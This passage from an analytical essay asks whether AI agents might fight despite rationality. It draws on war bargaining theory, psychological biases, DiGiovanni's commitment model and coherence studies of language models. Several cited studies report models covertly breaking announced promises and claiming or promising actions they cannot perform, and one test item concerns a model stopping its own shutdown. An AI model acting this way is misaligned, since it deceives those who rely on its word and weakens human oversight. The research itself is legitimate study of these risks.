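Some developers already penalize conduct directly. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes training an AI for long research tasks, in which the AI earns a reward for a correct answer but loses the whole reward if it calls more than one tool in any round. It is unclear whether an agent trained this way comes to care about the rule or just follows it out of habit, but in either case it doesn't choose purely by results.

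### Dynamical systems and optimizers

The objections so far would apply to any AI, but another is specific to language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) write in *The Hot Mess of AI* that large language models are "natively dynamical systems, not optimizers." A dynamical system is anything whose state changes step by step according to a rule. The weather is one, and it has no goal. When a language model writes, each new word changes the state from which it computes the next one, and nothing in this process guarantees that the words lead toward a goal.

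They argue that a model becomes an optimizer only if developers train it to be one, and that this is hard. The number of constraints a system must meet to make steady progress toward a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which it can vary. If each extra dimension doubled that number, a system with ten dimensions would have to meet about a thousand constraints, and one with twenty would have to meet about a million. They don't expect the difficulty to go away automatically as models grow. They also measured how consistent models' errors are, which is a separate question from whether models are optimizers by nature.

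However, training aims to make agents coherent over long tasks. *Long-MDR* rewards success on research that can take many rounds. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, describes a training method that uses complex tasks with checkable answers and enables agents to reason coherently over hundreds of turns. Training can also reduce some failures of rationality. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), language models update their beliefs incorrectly on new evidence, but do much better after training on the predictions of a model that updates correctly.

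The argument from constraints also seems to prove too much. Human brains are also dynamical systems with a huge number of dimensions, yet people complete long projects such as building cathedrals. An agent can reach a goal without making steady progress toward it. Hägele and colleagues' argument is therefore better evidence that learned agents will fall short of perfect optimization than that they will lack goals.

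### Imperfect agents and harm

An AI can fall well short of expected-utility maximization and still be dangerous. If it doesn't rank war and a settlement that gives it 55 relative to each other, it may choose war. An AI that refuses to make threats could still commit to demanding 60 and end up in conflict with a rival that has done the same. Hägele and colleagues add that even if future failures look more like industrial accidents than plots, AIs may coherently pursue bad goals that developers trained into them by mistake.

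Coherence would not make an AI safe either. *Revealed Rationality* notes that a model can satisfy the axioms while pursuing objectives its developers never wanted. Shah thinks developers will probably build AIs with goals, and denies only that the theorems show this.

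## The case that war comes from misjudgment and emotion

The claim that perfectly rational AIs could still fight comes from a theory about states, and many scholars think that theory explains human wars poorly. They argue that wars mostly start because leaders misjudge their enemies, deceive themselves about their own chances, or act out of fear and pride. If these scholars are right, the risk of war between AIs may depend less on how rational the AIs are than on which errors they make.

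### Misperception

Most of these errors are false beliefs or wrong expectations about others, not inconsistent choices. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) lists many from the two world wars. In 1914 all the participants expected a short war, and Germany expected Britain to stay neutral. In the 1930s the appeasers completely misread Hitler, and in the summer of 1939 Hitler doubted that Britain would fight.

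States can underestimate or exaggerate an opponent's hostility, and Jervis thinks exaggeration is more common. One reason is that threats are often more dramatic than cooperation. For example, hardly anyone noticed when the Soviet Union withdrew its troops from Finland after the Second World War. War is especially likely when a state exaggerates its rival's hostility and underestimates its strength, because war then looks both unavoidable and winnable.

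Leaders also assume that others can see their good intentions. During the Korean War, as American troops advanced toward the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders took it as evidence of unremitting Chinese hostility.

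Even a deliberate warning can go unnoticed. Shortly before the Spanish-American War, President McKinley gave a speech meant to warn Spain that it must make major concessions over Cuba or face American intervention. The Spanish were more worried about American aid to Cuban rebels, so they looked for passages about that and skimmed the paragraphs McKinley thought vital. Bargaining models usually assume that each side at least knows what the other has threatened.

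It is harder to show that misperceptions cause wars. Jervis thinks the Second World War would have happened without them, because a Britain and France that understood Hitler would have fought him earlier. The First World War is a better example of a war caused by misperception, since the leaders would probably have made concessions if they had known it would last four years. Jervis also points out that scholars study conflict more than peace, so nobody knows how accurately countries on good terms perceive each other. He suspects that routine and constraint keep them at peace more often than accurate perception does. If so, misperception has the same weakness as hidden information in Fearon's theory, because it is present during peace too.

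### Motivated error

Some errors persist because they spare a leader a painful choice. Jervis draws here on the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who studied such motivated errors in international crises. A leader who has staked a career on winning a piece of territory doesn't want to admit that they must either give it up or fight a bloody war for it. Believing that the other side will back down is more comfortable, and the leader may distort the evidence to keep believing it. The effort already put into winning the territory can also make it seem more valuable than it did at the start.

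In the account of commitment races, an agent binds itself because it already expects its rival to yield, but with motivated error the commitment comes first and produces that expectation. Jervis argues that in a game of Chicken, where even surrender is better than a crash, minimally rational leaders who stay in control can end up at war only if at least one of them irrevocably commits to acting on a mistaken belief. Motivated error makes this more likely, because leaders become worse at noticing their mistakes once they have committed themselves.

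Pessimism can have a similar effect. A state that expects its military position to worsen and sees little hope of a good settlement may exaggerate its chances of winning now, because otherwise it would have to accept that its problem has no solution. Fearon's model already gives a declining state a reason to attack early, and motivated error also leads it to overestimate its chances of success.

### Biases that favor hawks

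In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon (2009) reviewed the biases that psychologists had found in recent decades and concluded that nearly all of them favor hawkish decisions in a conflict. If a hawk and a dove both advise a leader, these biases make the hawk's arguments more persuasive than they deserve to be.

Overconfidence is one of the seven biases they discuss. In one survey, 94% of university professors rated themselves better teachers than the average at their institution. In another study, people who had started small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, though only about one in three succeeded.

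Another bias is the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining what others do by their character and neglecting their circumstances. In one experiment, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimated what the writers really thought. They inferred that a pro-Castro essay came from a Castro supporter even when they knew the writer had been told which side to argue. When an enemy does something friendly, people tend to make the opposite error and attribute it to circumstances. A hawk can therefore claim to be right whether the enemy attacks or makes concessions.

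These two biases distort beliefs, while attitudes to loss can make choices inconsistent. Jervis reports that most people prefer a certain $10 to a 20% chance of $55, but would rather take a 20% chance of losing $55 than lose $10 for certain. The gamble comes to $11 on average, whether gained or lost, so most people choose the worse average in both cases. What counts as a loss depends on the starting point. A leader who compares the options with today's peace may gamble to avoid any casualties, while one who compares the same options with the deaths expected in a war may prefer whatever is certain to save some lives.

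Jervis's analysis also suggests that the biases are less uniformly hawkish than Kahneman and Renshon claim. If striking first would bring certain retaliation and waiting offers a small chance of avoiding war, the same dislike of certain losses favors waiting. A leader may also avoid a terrible choice by refusing to believe that the enemy is about to attack, which helps keep the peace.

### Experiments

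Most of the evidence for these biases comes from experiments that did not involve conflict. An exception, described by Kahneman and Renshon, is a 2006 wargame by Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues. The players came from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, and not all were students. Before the game, they ranked themselves against the other players. In each of six rounds, they divided their imaginary country's wealth among the military, infrastructure and cash, and they could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. The researchers paid them for taking part and promised bonuses for winning.

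Players were generally too optimistic, and those who launched unprovoked attacks were especially likely to be overconfident. The link between overconfidence and attacks was statistically significant only for men. The researchers did not assign confidence at random, so the result doesn't show that overconfidence caused the attacks. A taste for aggression could have produced both.

Leaders usually make decisions about war with advisers, who might correct their mistakes. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), by Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes and colleagues, reports three large experiments on whether groups are less biased than individuals. The biases studied were taking risks to avoid losses, seeing harm as intentional, and valuing a proposal less because a rival made it. Groups were about as biased as individuals. Having a leader rather than deciding as equals made no significant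 difference, and diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people. This is good evidence against assuming that discussion removes bias, although the participants were members of the public playing advisers, with less experience and less at stake than a real cabinet.

### Whether rational rivals would stay optimistic

Fearon allowed that rational leaders could disagree about who would win if each knew something the other didn't. Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that, under certain conditions, mutual optimism about a war's outcome can't lead two rational sides to fight, even if they have private information.

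Their example is a bet on dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each also pays a small fee. Suppose Alice rolls a 4. This would be a good bet against a random roll, but Bob would reason the same way and play only with a 4 or more, so the best she can hope for is a tie. Both should therefore refuse with a 4. Then a player with a 5 can at best tie, so both should refuse with a 5 as well. That leaves only a 6, and two players with a 6 would tie and lose the fee, so nobody plays.

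When generals receive good reports about their own troops, the enemy's willingness to fight is evidence that the enemy has good reports too. If both sides take this into account, at least one should prefer to settle. Leaders who stay confident as a determined enemy prepares for battle therefore seem to be making the kind of mistake that the critics describe. However, Fey and Ramsay show that their result still holds for some leaders who make mistakes by taking information at face value or ignoring part of it.

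The result assumes that war needs the consent of both sides and that either can choose a settlement instead. A country invaded without warning doesn't have that choice. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that the standard models explain how optimism leads to war without this kind of error. One way is through a trade-off between risk and return, as when A demands 90 instead of 70 because B will probably accept. A knows that B may fight, but by the time A learns that B has chosen to fight, it is too late to change the demand. The other way is through costly signaling, such as mobilizing troops to show resolve.

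Fey and Ramsay accept that rational wars can occur when one side can start them alone, but they point out that in some of these wars only one side is optimistic. In *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (2016), they conclude that mutual optimism is "at best a partial explanation for war." Their argument is a good reason to doubt that rational rivals would both confidently enter a war that either could prevent, but it doesn't rule out the wars in Fearon's model.

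### What the rational theory leaves unexplained

Critics can also draw on Erik Gartzke's argument in *War Is in the Error Term* that rational theory can't explain why one crisis ends in war and another doesn't. Rational states adjust their demands to everything they know about each other, so known facts change the terms of the deal rather than cause a war. Facts a state doesn't know can't influence its demand. Whether war breaks out then depends on the errors in the states' guesses, and rational guesses are right on average. Gartzke compares such a state to an archer who has already allowed for the wind, so the remaining misses follow no pattern.

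If leaders' misjudgments follow a pattern, such as regularly overrating their own armies, psychology can explain errors that the rational theory has to treat as chance. Critics could use this to challenge the rational theory, but they would still need evidence that the pattern exists.

Gartzke's example somewhat overstates the problem. Two states dispute $100, and each has an even chance of winning a war. War costs A $20, while B's cost is private. He concludes that A should aim its demand at the average opponent, which makes war as likely as peace. But suppose B's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50. A should then demand $65, and B fights 30% of the time. If the range is only $0 to $30, A should demand $55, and the risk of war falls to about 17%. We can therefore use the theory to identify which disputes are more dangerous, even though we can't use it to identify which B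 will fight.

### How defenders of the rational theory reply

Defenders of the rational model can treat it as a baseline. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, compare it to Galileo's ideal vacuum, in which an object keeps moving at a constant speed. Nobody expects to find those conditions in ordinary life, but the ideal shows what needs explaining. Scholars can likewise imagine a world of efficient bargaining without war and ask what keeps the real world from matching it, and bias can be one of the answers.

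Many psychological causes also fit into the model as changes to beliefs or costs. In the earlier example, A has a 60% chance of winning a resource worth 100, war costs each side 10, and both sides prefer any share for A between 50 and 70 to fighting. If overconfidence raises A's estimate of its chances to 75%, A needs at least 65, so a deal is still possible. At 85% it needs 75, which is more than B will give. Kahneman and Renshon write that wars generally occur when the two sides' estimates of victory add up to more than 100%. In this example they have to add up to more than 120%, because the combined cost of fighting is 20% of the resource's value. Pride, like spite, can instead make fighting seem less costly, which narrows the bargaining range.

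Behavior that looks like a mistake may also be rational given what the leaders knew or valued. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 and lost, but Jervis argues that its leaders didn't need to expect victory to choose war. They thought that giving up China would mean sacrificing their national survival, so even a poor chance of winning could seem better than backing down.

Lake and Wan call doubts about leaders' rationality the major challenge to bargaining theory. Many scholars respond by looking at decision-makers' incentives. A war that is bad for a country can help its leader stay in office, and then the country behaves irrationally even if the leader doesn't.

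The 2003 Iraq War tests how far these replies go. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, Lake (2010) agrees that Iraq's inability to make credible promises was central, but argues that hidden information was not an important obstacle, because both governments had formed "self-deluding beliefs and expectations." He calls for a new behavioral theory of war.

Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War*, reply that a rational account is enough to explain the war. The United States could not be sure of detecting an Iraqi nuclear program in time, and the September 11 attacks had made it less willing to accept that risk. War with Iraq seemed much less harmful than facing a nuclear-armed Iraq later, whereas North Korea could have responded to an attack by doing terrible damage with conventional weapons. Saddam Hussein had reason to remain ambiguous about his weapons because he also wanted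 to deter Iran and opponents at home.

Lake answered that everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons, so uncertainty wasn't the problem. He also asked why Saddam didn't tell the truth about his weapons programs when war was almost certain, and why the administration failed to consider what it would cost to govern Iraq afterward. Debs and Monteiro countered that officials couldn't rule the programs out but weren't certain they existed. They accepted that there were misperceptions but said these weren't necessary for the war, and so weren't really causes of it.

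That last step seems too quick, because showing that rational leaders might have fought the same war doesn't show that these leaders fought it for the reasons rational leaders would have had. Texting may have caused a driver's crash even if a careful driver could have skidded on the same ice.

The difference also affects what would prevent a war. Inspections should help if the problem is hidden information, but leaders who are protecting a belief they need may explain away whatever the inspectors find. Representing overconfidence in the model as a higher estimated chance of victory hides this difference, because the model doesn't specify whether evidence can lower the estimate.

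### Which causes could carry over to AI

AIs could learn some of these errors from human writing. A language model trained to predict text learns how people describe their enemies, which often means blaming an enemy's character and overlooking its fears. The training text also includes psychologists' warnings about this habit, but knowing about a bias may not cure it. Kahneman and Renshon cite studies in which students who had learned about the attribution error went on making it. Developers might train the habit out of a model if they think to test for it. Researchers have also begun to put language models in simulated crises, which provides more direct evidence than analogies with people.

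AIs could also make errors that people don't, and these would require only inaccurate beliefs, not emotion or inconsistent preferences. An AI that learned to fight in simulations against weaker opponents and won 80% of the time may be just as confident in a conflict with an equal. An AI that trained mostly against copies of itself may expect every rival to understand its signals, and then it could fail as McKinley did with Spain. Copies of one model would probably share such errors, so asking ten of them for advice might add little to asking one.

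Fear is partly a feeling and partly an expectation, and the expectation can start a war on its own. Jervis describes a crisis in which each side would prefer peace but would rather strike first than be struck. If one side believes the other is about to attack, attacking first makes sense, and each side's belief depends on what it thinks the other believes. Two AIs with no feelings could end up in the same crisis. They might avoid the panic and exhaustion that affect human leaders, but an AI that has to decide in seconds may also lack the time to check a false alarm.

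Honor is easiest to treat as a preference that makes conflict more likely. An AI could consider yielding to a threat bad in itself and still be coherent. An AI with no sense of honor might also refuse to yield, in order to protect its reputation, so an outside observer would have trouble telling the two apart.

Divided decision-making could carry over to AI systems most directly, because it doesn't depend on psychology. Slantchev notes that the people who decide on war may be biased toward fighting when they gain more from it, or suffer less, than their society does. An AI negotiating for a company could be in the same position if its developers reward it for the deals it wins but don't penalize it for the damage a failed negotiation does to others. A system made up of many AIs can also be divided. One might negotiate while another prepares an attack in case the talks fail, and a rival that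 notices the preparations may not believe the negotiator. Even if each AI did its own job well, the system would not be acting like a single agent with one goal.

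## The case that conflict needs much less than ideal rationality

An AI may not need to be ideally rational, or badly biased, to end up in a conflict that both sides regret. DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, made this case in 2026. He began with the theory of programs that read each other's code and removed several assumptions that real AIs might not meet. He still assumes two agents that have some idea of what their choices will lead to and can bind themselves in ways the other can check. He thinks such agents could still commit to incompatible demands.

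### The model

Two AIs, Alice and Bob, want the same resource, such as computing power, a legal settlement, or control over the values of a successor AI they are training together. When they bargain, each reports a demand and what it will do if talks fail, such as walking away or attacking. If the demands are compatible, they split the resource. If not, each does what it said it would.

Each agent has a program that sets its demand and can take the other agent's program into account. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise insist on half.

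Before they bargain, the agents must choose their programs. At any moment an agent can bind itself, perhaps only partly, for example by ruling out any share below 50% or by handing its remaining decisions to a successor. It can open or close a channel for learning what the other has committed to, such as a server that both trust. Or it can prepare by thinking longer or building better ways to commit. This phase ends when each agent knows which program the other has chosen.

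An agent might close its channel for the same reason a driver in Chicken might visibly put on a blindfold. If Alice is working on a sophisticated program that she can't yet commit to, Bob has less reason to commit to a high demand in the meantime if he can see that her channel is closed.

The model doesn't assume that the agents maximize expected utility, share a decision theory, have well-calibrated beliefs about each other's commitments, or play a Nash equilibrium. It also doesn't require them to commit at the same moment or be able to verify each other's full source code. It does assume that all commitments are fully credible, that neither side has private information, and that only two agents interact, which leaves out reputation. It also omits the choices of human developers, such as training AIs to cooperate.

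DiGiovanni doesn't claim that these simplifications are trivial. He expects real AIs to have private information and to make commitments that aren't fully credible, but he doubts that this would change which remedies look most promising. He may be right about remedies, but we can't infer from this how often AIs would fight.

With no private information, Alice and Bob each know how strong the other is. They can also make any promise binding, so it isn't obvious why they would ever fight.

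### Alice, Bob and the server

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100, and a fight would leave each with 10. Bob could avoid a fight by reading Alice's program on the server before he chooses his own. If he finds that it demands 70, he can settle for 30.

But Alice can write her program to demand more if Bob looked first. If he did, he probably wanted to fit his program to her demand, so he will probably concede. If she can't do that, she can watch the server and lock in a high demand once Bob has used it.

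Suppose Bob expects Alice to demand 70 if he looks, which would leave him 30. If he instead commits to demanding 50 without looking, he gets 50 if her program demands only 50 from agents that didn't look, and 10 if it demands 70 from everyone. Let r be the probability he assigns to the first case. His expected payoff from not looking is then 50r + 10(1 − r) = 10 + 40r, which is more than 30 when r is above 1/2. If r is 0.8, Bob expects 42 from not looking and accepts a 20% risk of a fight. If Alice would demand 85 from anyone who looked, looking would get Bob only 15, and he would rather not look whenever r is above 1/8.

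Bob might build the caution into his program instead, by having it ask for 50 and drop to 30 if this clashes with Alice's demand. But Alice's program can search for this fallback and demand 70 whenever it finds it. Bob then faces the same choice as before, between 30 with the fallback and 10 + 40r without it.

Both steps require that Alice can tell what Bob did. If Bob could secretly read her program, he would share equally with an Alice who asked for half, settle for 30 with one who asked for 70, and never fight. But an Alice who suspected this would have reason to demand 70 from everyone, and would end up fighting a Bob who had committed blindly to 50.

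The problem resembles Kokotajlo's commitment race, but it doesn't depend on time pressure. Bob has the same reason not to look even if he has years to decide.

Perhaps Alice and Bob could make matching demands without seeing each other's. Two exact copies of an AI with the same information would choose the same demand, so each could reason that if it asks for half, the other will too. DiGiovanni points out that a shared decision theory isn't enough for this, because the agents may still see the dispute differently. Suppose two AIs dispute the use of a data center. The first AI's owner paid 60% of the cost, and the second AI's owner does 60% of the work of running it. Both AIs think that shares should reflect contributions, but if the first starts by looking at money and the second by looking at work, each asks for 60%.

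Very capable AIs might instead converge on whichever way of bargaining works best, as engineers converge on good designs for bridges. DiGiovanni replied in his 2023 post on confusions about game theory that how well a way of bargaining works depends on who is on the other side. An AI whose early rivals mostly gave in may learn to demand more than one whose early rivals fought back. AIs might also face a high-stakes dispute long before they are capable enough to converge.

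One reader asked why people couldn't leave these problems to the AIs, which should be good at solving them. DiGiovanni answered that an AI can be very good at problems that involve only itself, or where everyone wants the same outcome, and still be bad at handling conflict. He also worried that people might commit early AIs to a bad policy before the AIs could think about it.

He claims only that nothing guarantees compatible demands. He rejects the stronger claims that miscoordination is inevitable and that risking a costly conflict is always rational.

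### Why he doesn't predict equilibrium

If Bob looks at the server, he and Alice end up in a Nash equilibrium. He accepts 30 because she has committed to 70, and she demands 70 because he will accept. But Bob may expect to do better by not finding out what she has committed to. DiGiovanni knows of no standard justification for predicting equilibrium that accounts for this reason to stay ignorant, and considers three replies to his argument.

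The most serious objection is that rational agents who interact repeatedly learn to approach equilibrium, as the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 under certain conditions. DiGiovanni responds that Alice may not be able to predict from Bob's record what he will do in this dispute. Bob made his past choices using beliefs that he has since revised, perhaps with less at stake and a court to appeal to. If he accepted 40% in a thousand disputes over delivery fees, and they are now bargaining over a country's power grid, Alice could reasonably conclude either that he is accommodating or that he concedes only when little is at stake.

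Another reply is that a rational agent can predict other rational agents by looking at its own reasoning. DiGiovanni thinks there are probably several clusters of rational agents, and this method works only within a cluster. An AI might predict its own copies very well but misjudge a model from another company.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on both replies. In the study, groups of five language-model agents played ten rounds of simple games. In each round, the agents made a private plan, announced what they would do, and then acted. When groups mixed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, some models treated announcements as binding and others did not. This produced gaps in payoffs that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, as one would expect if each model best predicts copies of itself.

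The evidence on learning is more mixed. In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, diners split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Groups made up only of Claude agents broke every announcement they made in the first round but only 6% in the second. So models can adjust quickly in some settings, but ten rounds is very little experience, and none of the games had the stakes of a real dispute.

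The remaining reply is that equilibrium models fit observed behavior well. DiGiovanni answers that people routinely depart from equilibrium, even in games much simpler than a contest between conditional commitments. This is true, but not all departures lead to conflict. For example, many people cooperate with a stranger in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

DiGiovanni recommends asking what each agent could plausibly believe about the other, and why, instead of relying on equilibrium. He quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who wrote in 1996 that other agents' acts are "just facts about an uncertain world." This approach seems more realistic to me, but it makes precise predictions hard. The 20% risk of a fight in the example comes entirely from setting r at 0.8, and we have no good way to estimate r for real AIs.

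### How far present models meet the conditions

Alice and Bob still have to weigh consequences, model each other and commit credibly. For DiGiovanni, weighing consequences can be any way of comparing actions by how good and how likely their results are. He is wary of explanations such as "Bob doesn't want to be exploited" unless somebody shows why Bob would reason that way. But language models learned from the writing of people who hate being exploited, so they might refuse to look at the server for that reason alone. Such an AI could end up in the same fight, even though it wouldn't fit his explanation.

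Current models do respond to consequences when someone spells them out. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine language models the rules of a game, what the other players had announced and what the model itself had supposedly announced. The models acted differently from their own announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. In games with only two options, they took more than 70% of the opportunities to gain by breaking a promise. Most of the models usually broke their promises without mentioning it in their reasoning. These games are very simple, though, and the language models that negotiated car sales failed to use what they knew about the other side.

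Models can also predict what a rival's program will do, at least in easy cases. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) collected 239 programs that play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked models whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Models were less accurate on programs that act partly at random. In a further experiment, agents wrote their own programs, read their opponent's previous program and adapted to it.

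Newer models would probably do better, but Bob's problem is harder than this test, since he has to predict how Alice's program will react to his decision to read it. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that current models are "mostly poor" at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, which involve similar questions. But poor predictions don't make Alice and Bob safer, because Bob stays away from the server based on what he believes about Alice, whether or not it is true.

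Present models fall furthest short on credible commitment. Breaking an announcement carried no penalty in either set of games, so even an ideally rational player would have broken some of them. The results still give a rival little reason to trust a model's word. In the repeated games, Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement when the group's reward depended on its least hardworking member. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.6% of its announcements in a game about a bar that is only fun when fewer than half the players go. Each model's honesty also varied widely from game to game, so a good record in one kind of dispute is weak evidence of honesty in another.

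A model may also promise something it can't do. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 293 requests, such as a reminder to pay the rent tomorrow morning. Four small open-weight models, with no tools and no information about their situation, promised or claimed to have done things they couldn't do in 45.9% of replies. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, was 4.4%, mainly because it declined or asked a question. Every model sometimes promised a follow-up without using the tool that would have made it happen. Similarly, a chatbot that runs only when a user writes to it can't carry out a threat to attack next Tuesday, even if the threat is sincere.

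An AI could write a short program to bargain for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that such a program is easier to inspect than a neural network's weights, but a rival would still need proof that the program controls the disputed resource. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, note that agents usually have only partial access to each other. An agent might be able to question a deployed model without seeing its weights, or might know only that the same company made them both.

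Duclaux and colleagues found in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments that greater transparency led to more cooperation. But the Prisoner's Dilemma is a favorable case for transparency, because both players want the same deal and only need to trust each other. Alice and Bob disagree about which deal to make, and transparency is part of their problem, since Bob could safely read Alice's program if she couldn't tell that he had.

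Credible commitment therefore now seems to be the most important assumption. Crude reasoning and false beliefs can leave the danger unchanged or increase it, but Alice's clause is useless if she can't bind herself to it. Bob could look, refuse her demand for 70 and hold out for 50, which she would rather accept than fight.

However, Bob may look and still be unsure that Alice's program will stick to 70. If he thinks it will with probability k, holding out for 50 is worth 50(1 − k) + 10k = 50 − 40k to him. Conceding is worth 30, so he concedes if k is above one half. If k is 0.4, he holds out, and if Alice's program does stick to 70, they fight. AIs that can bind themselves but can't yet prove it might therefore fight even when each has looked.

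## How coherent present language models are

Researchers have started to test whether language models come closer to the idealized agent as they improve, which is partly an empirical question. They use "coherence" for three separate things: whether the preferences a model states fit together, whether the model acts on them, and whether it makes the same mistakes each time it attempts a task. A model can do well on one and badly on another. None of the tests covers a model's expectations about rivals or its ability to make binding commitments.

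### Stated preferences

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a ceramic coffee mug, physicists discovering a new particle, or the model stopping an attempt to shut it down. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked each model which event it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question twenty times, ten in each order, so that a model that always picked the first option would count as undecided.

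They then looked for utilities that would account for the answers. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If $5,000 has an average utility of 1, a mug has an average utility of 0, and both have a spread of 1, the model should pick the money 76% of the time. If no set of numbers reproduces the answers well, the preferences don't fit together.

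The researchers tested the utilities on choices they had held back from the fitting. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the utilities predicted 92.0% of these choices correctly, compared with 50.3% for a program that answers at random. Accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the groups of three outcomes, whereas 25% would be expected if a model chose at random between each pair.

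Some of the questions concerned lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Mazeika and colleagues found that the gap between the utility a model gave a lottery and the expected utility of the lottery's outcomes shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. This supports the view that more capable models are more coherent in the sense of the four axioms.

The support is weakest for completeness. A model that doesn't rank a mug against a pet parrot still has to choose one, and if it always chooses the same one, the method records a firm preference. The researchers treated growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness but noted that decisiveness alone doesn't show whether preferences are coherent. A better test would improve one option slightly and check whether the choice changes, as in the example of the egg that comes with a dollar.

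Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Incoherent Values?*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each statement they took from the earlier study, making a seven-step ladder. A ladder about wildlife, for instance, might run from saving one whale to saving every whale. Human reviewers flagged faulty ladders for revision, another model checked them all, and 100 of the 146 remained. The researchers then compared every step with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder, twenty times each, which came to about 420,000 questions per model.

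If a model prefers saving a hundred whales to a new concert hall, it should also prefer saving a thousand whales to the concert hall. So as the statements on a ladder get stronger, the model should pick them over a given comparison statement at least as often. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement gives a series of seven results, and each model produces 3,000 series. The model's score is the share of series in which it never picks the ladder's statement less often than at the previous step.

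The average score across 16 model configurations was 59.5%. Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1%. GLM-4.5 Base, which lacks the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, scored lowest, at 10.1%. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the stronger one 97.3% of the time. They could evidently tell which step was better, so many of the drops amount to circular preferences. In the example, the model would prefer a thousand whales to a hundred, a hundred whales to the concert hall, and the concert hall to a thousand whales. A trader could exploit this cycle with a money pump.

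The two studies' headline numbers conflict less than they seem to, because the ladder score is very strict. A model that got each of the six steps right 92% of the time, independently, would get all six right only 61% of the time. Most models did respond to the ladders: a statistical test found a rising trend in 77.2% of the series, and a step's position helped to predict held-out choices. So the models' preferences mostly follow the order of the ladder, with errors at some steps.

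The score can also be too generous. A series in which the model rejects the ladder's statement at every step counts as a success, because the picks never become less frequent. Such answers may be consistent, since someone might want the concert hall more than any number of whales, but they are also an easy way to pass. Opus 4.6 had unusually flat results, and with reasoning only 58.0% of its series showed a rising trend, so part of its lead may come from responding little to the steps.

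| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that coherence rises with size. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. The researchers suggest that distillation, or training a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more coherent than the original. This is a guess, but if it is right, the effect of size is hard to study, because a small model may get its preferences from a larger one. The earlier study's upward trend includes models as small as Llama 3.2 1B, which may not have understood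 some questions. Coherence could rise as models learn to understand the questions and then level off.

Reasoning, where the model writes out its thoughts before answering, raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models a lot and those of Nemotron and Opus slightly, but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's. With reasoning, the share of series with a rising trend also fell by 9 to 12 percentage points in the GPT-5.4 models, so some of their improvement may again come from flatter series. Scores were lowest on personal freedom and religion, where people disagree, and highest on life and species, where they disagree less. With reasoning, the averages ranged from 39% on personal freedom to 89% on life and species. Models may be reproducing contradictions from their training data. If so, their preferences would be least reliable on contested questions, which are what disputes are usually about.

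In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on the four axioms and also found that models that reasoned before answering complied more often. Qwen3-4B, a small model, took a gamble almost exactly when its expected value was higher than the sure amount on offer. But it also strongly preferred gambles with known odds to equally valuable ones with unknown odds. People share this preference, but it fits poorly with Savage's theorem, in which an agent treats an unknown chance as a definite probability.

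Its consistency was also easy to disturb. When prompted to play a frightened character, the model almost never gambled, and when prompted to act angry, it took gambles that paid less on average than the sure amount. Injecting an emotion directly into the model's activations had milder effects. A rival's threat could conceivably have a similar effect to the prompts, though reading a frightening message is different from being told to be afraid.

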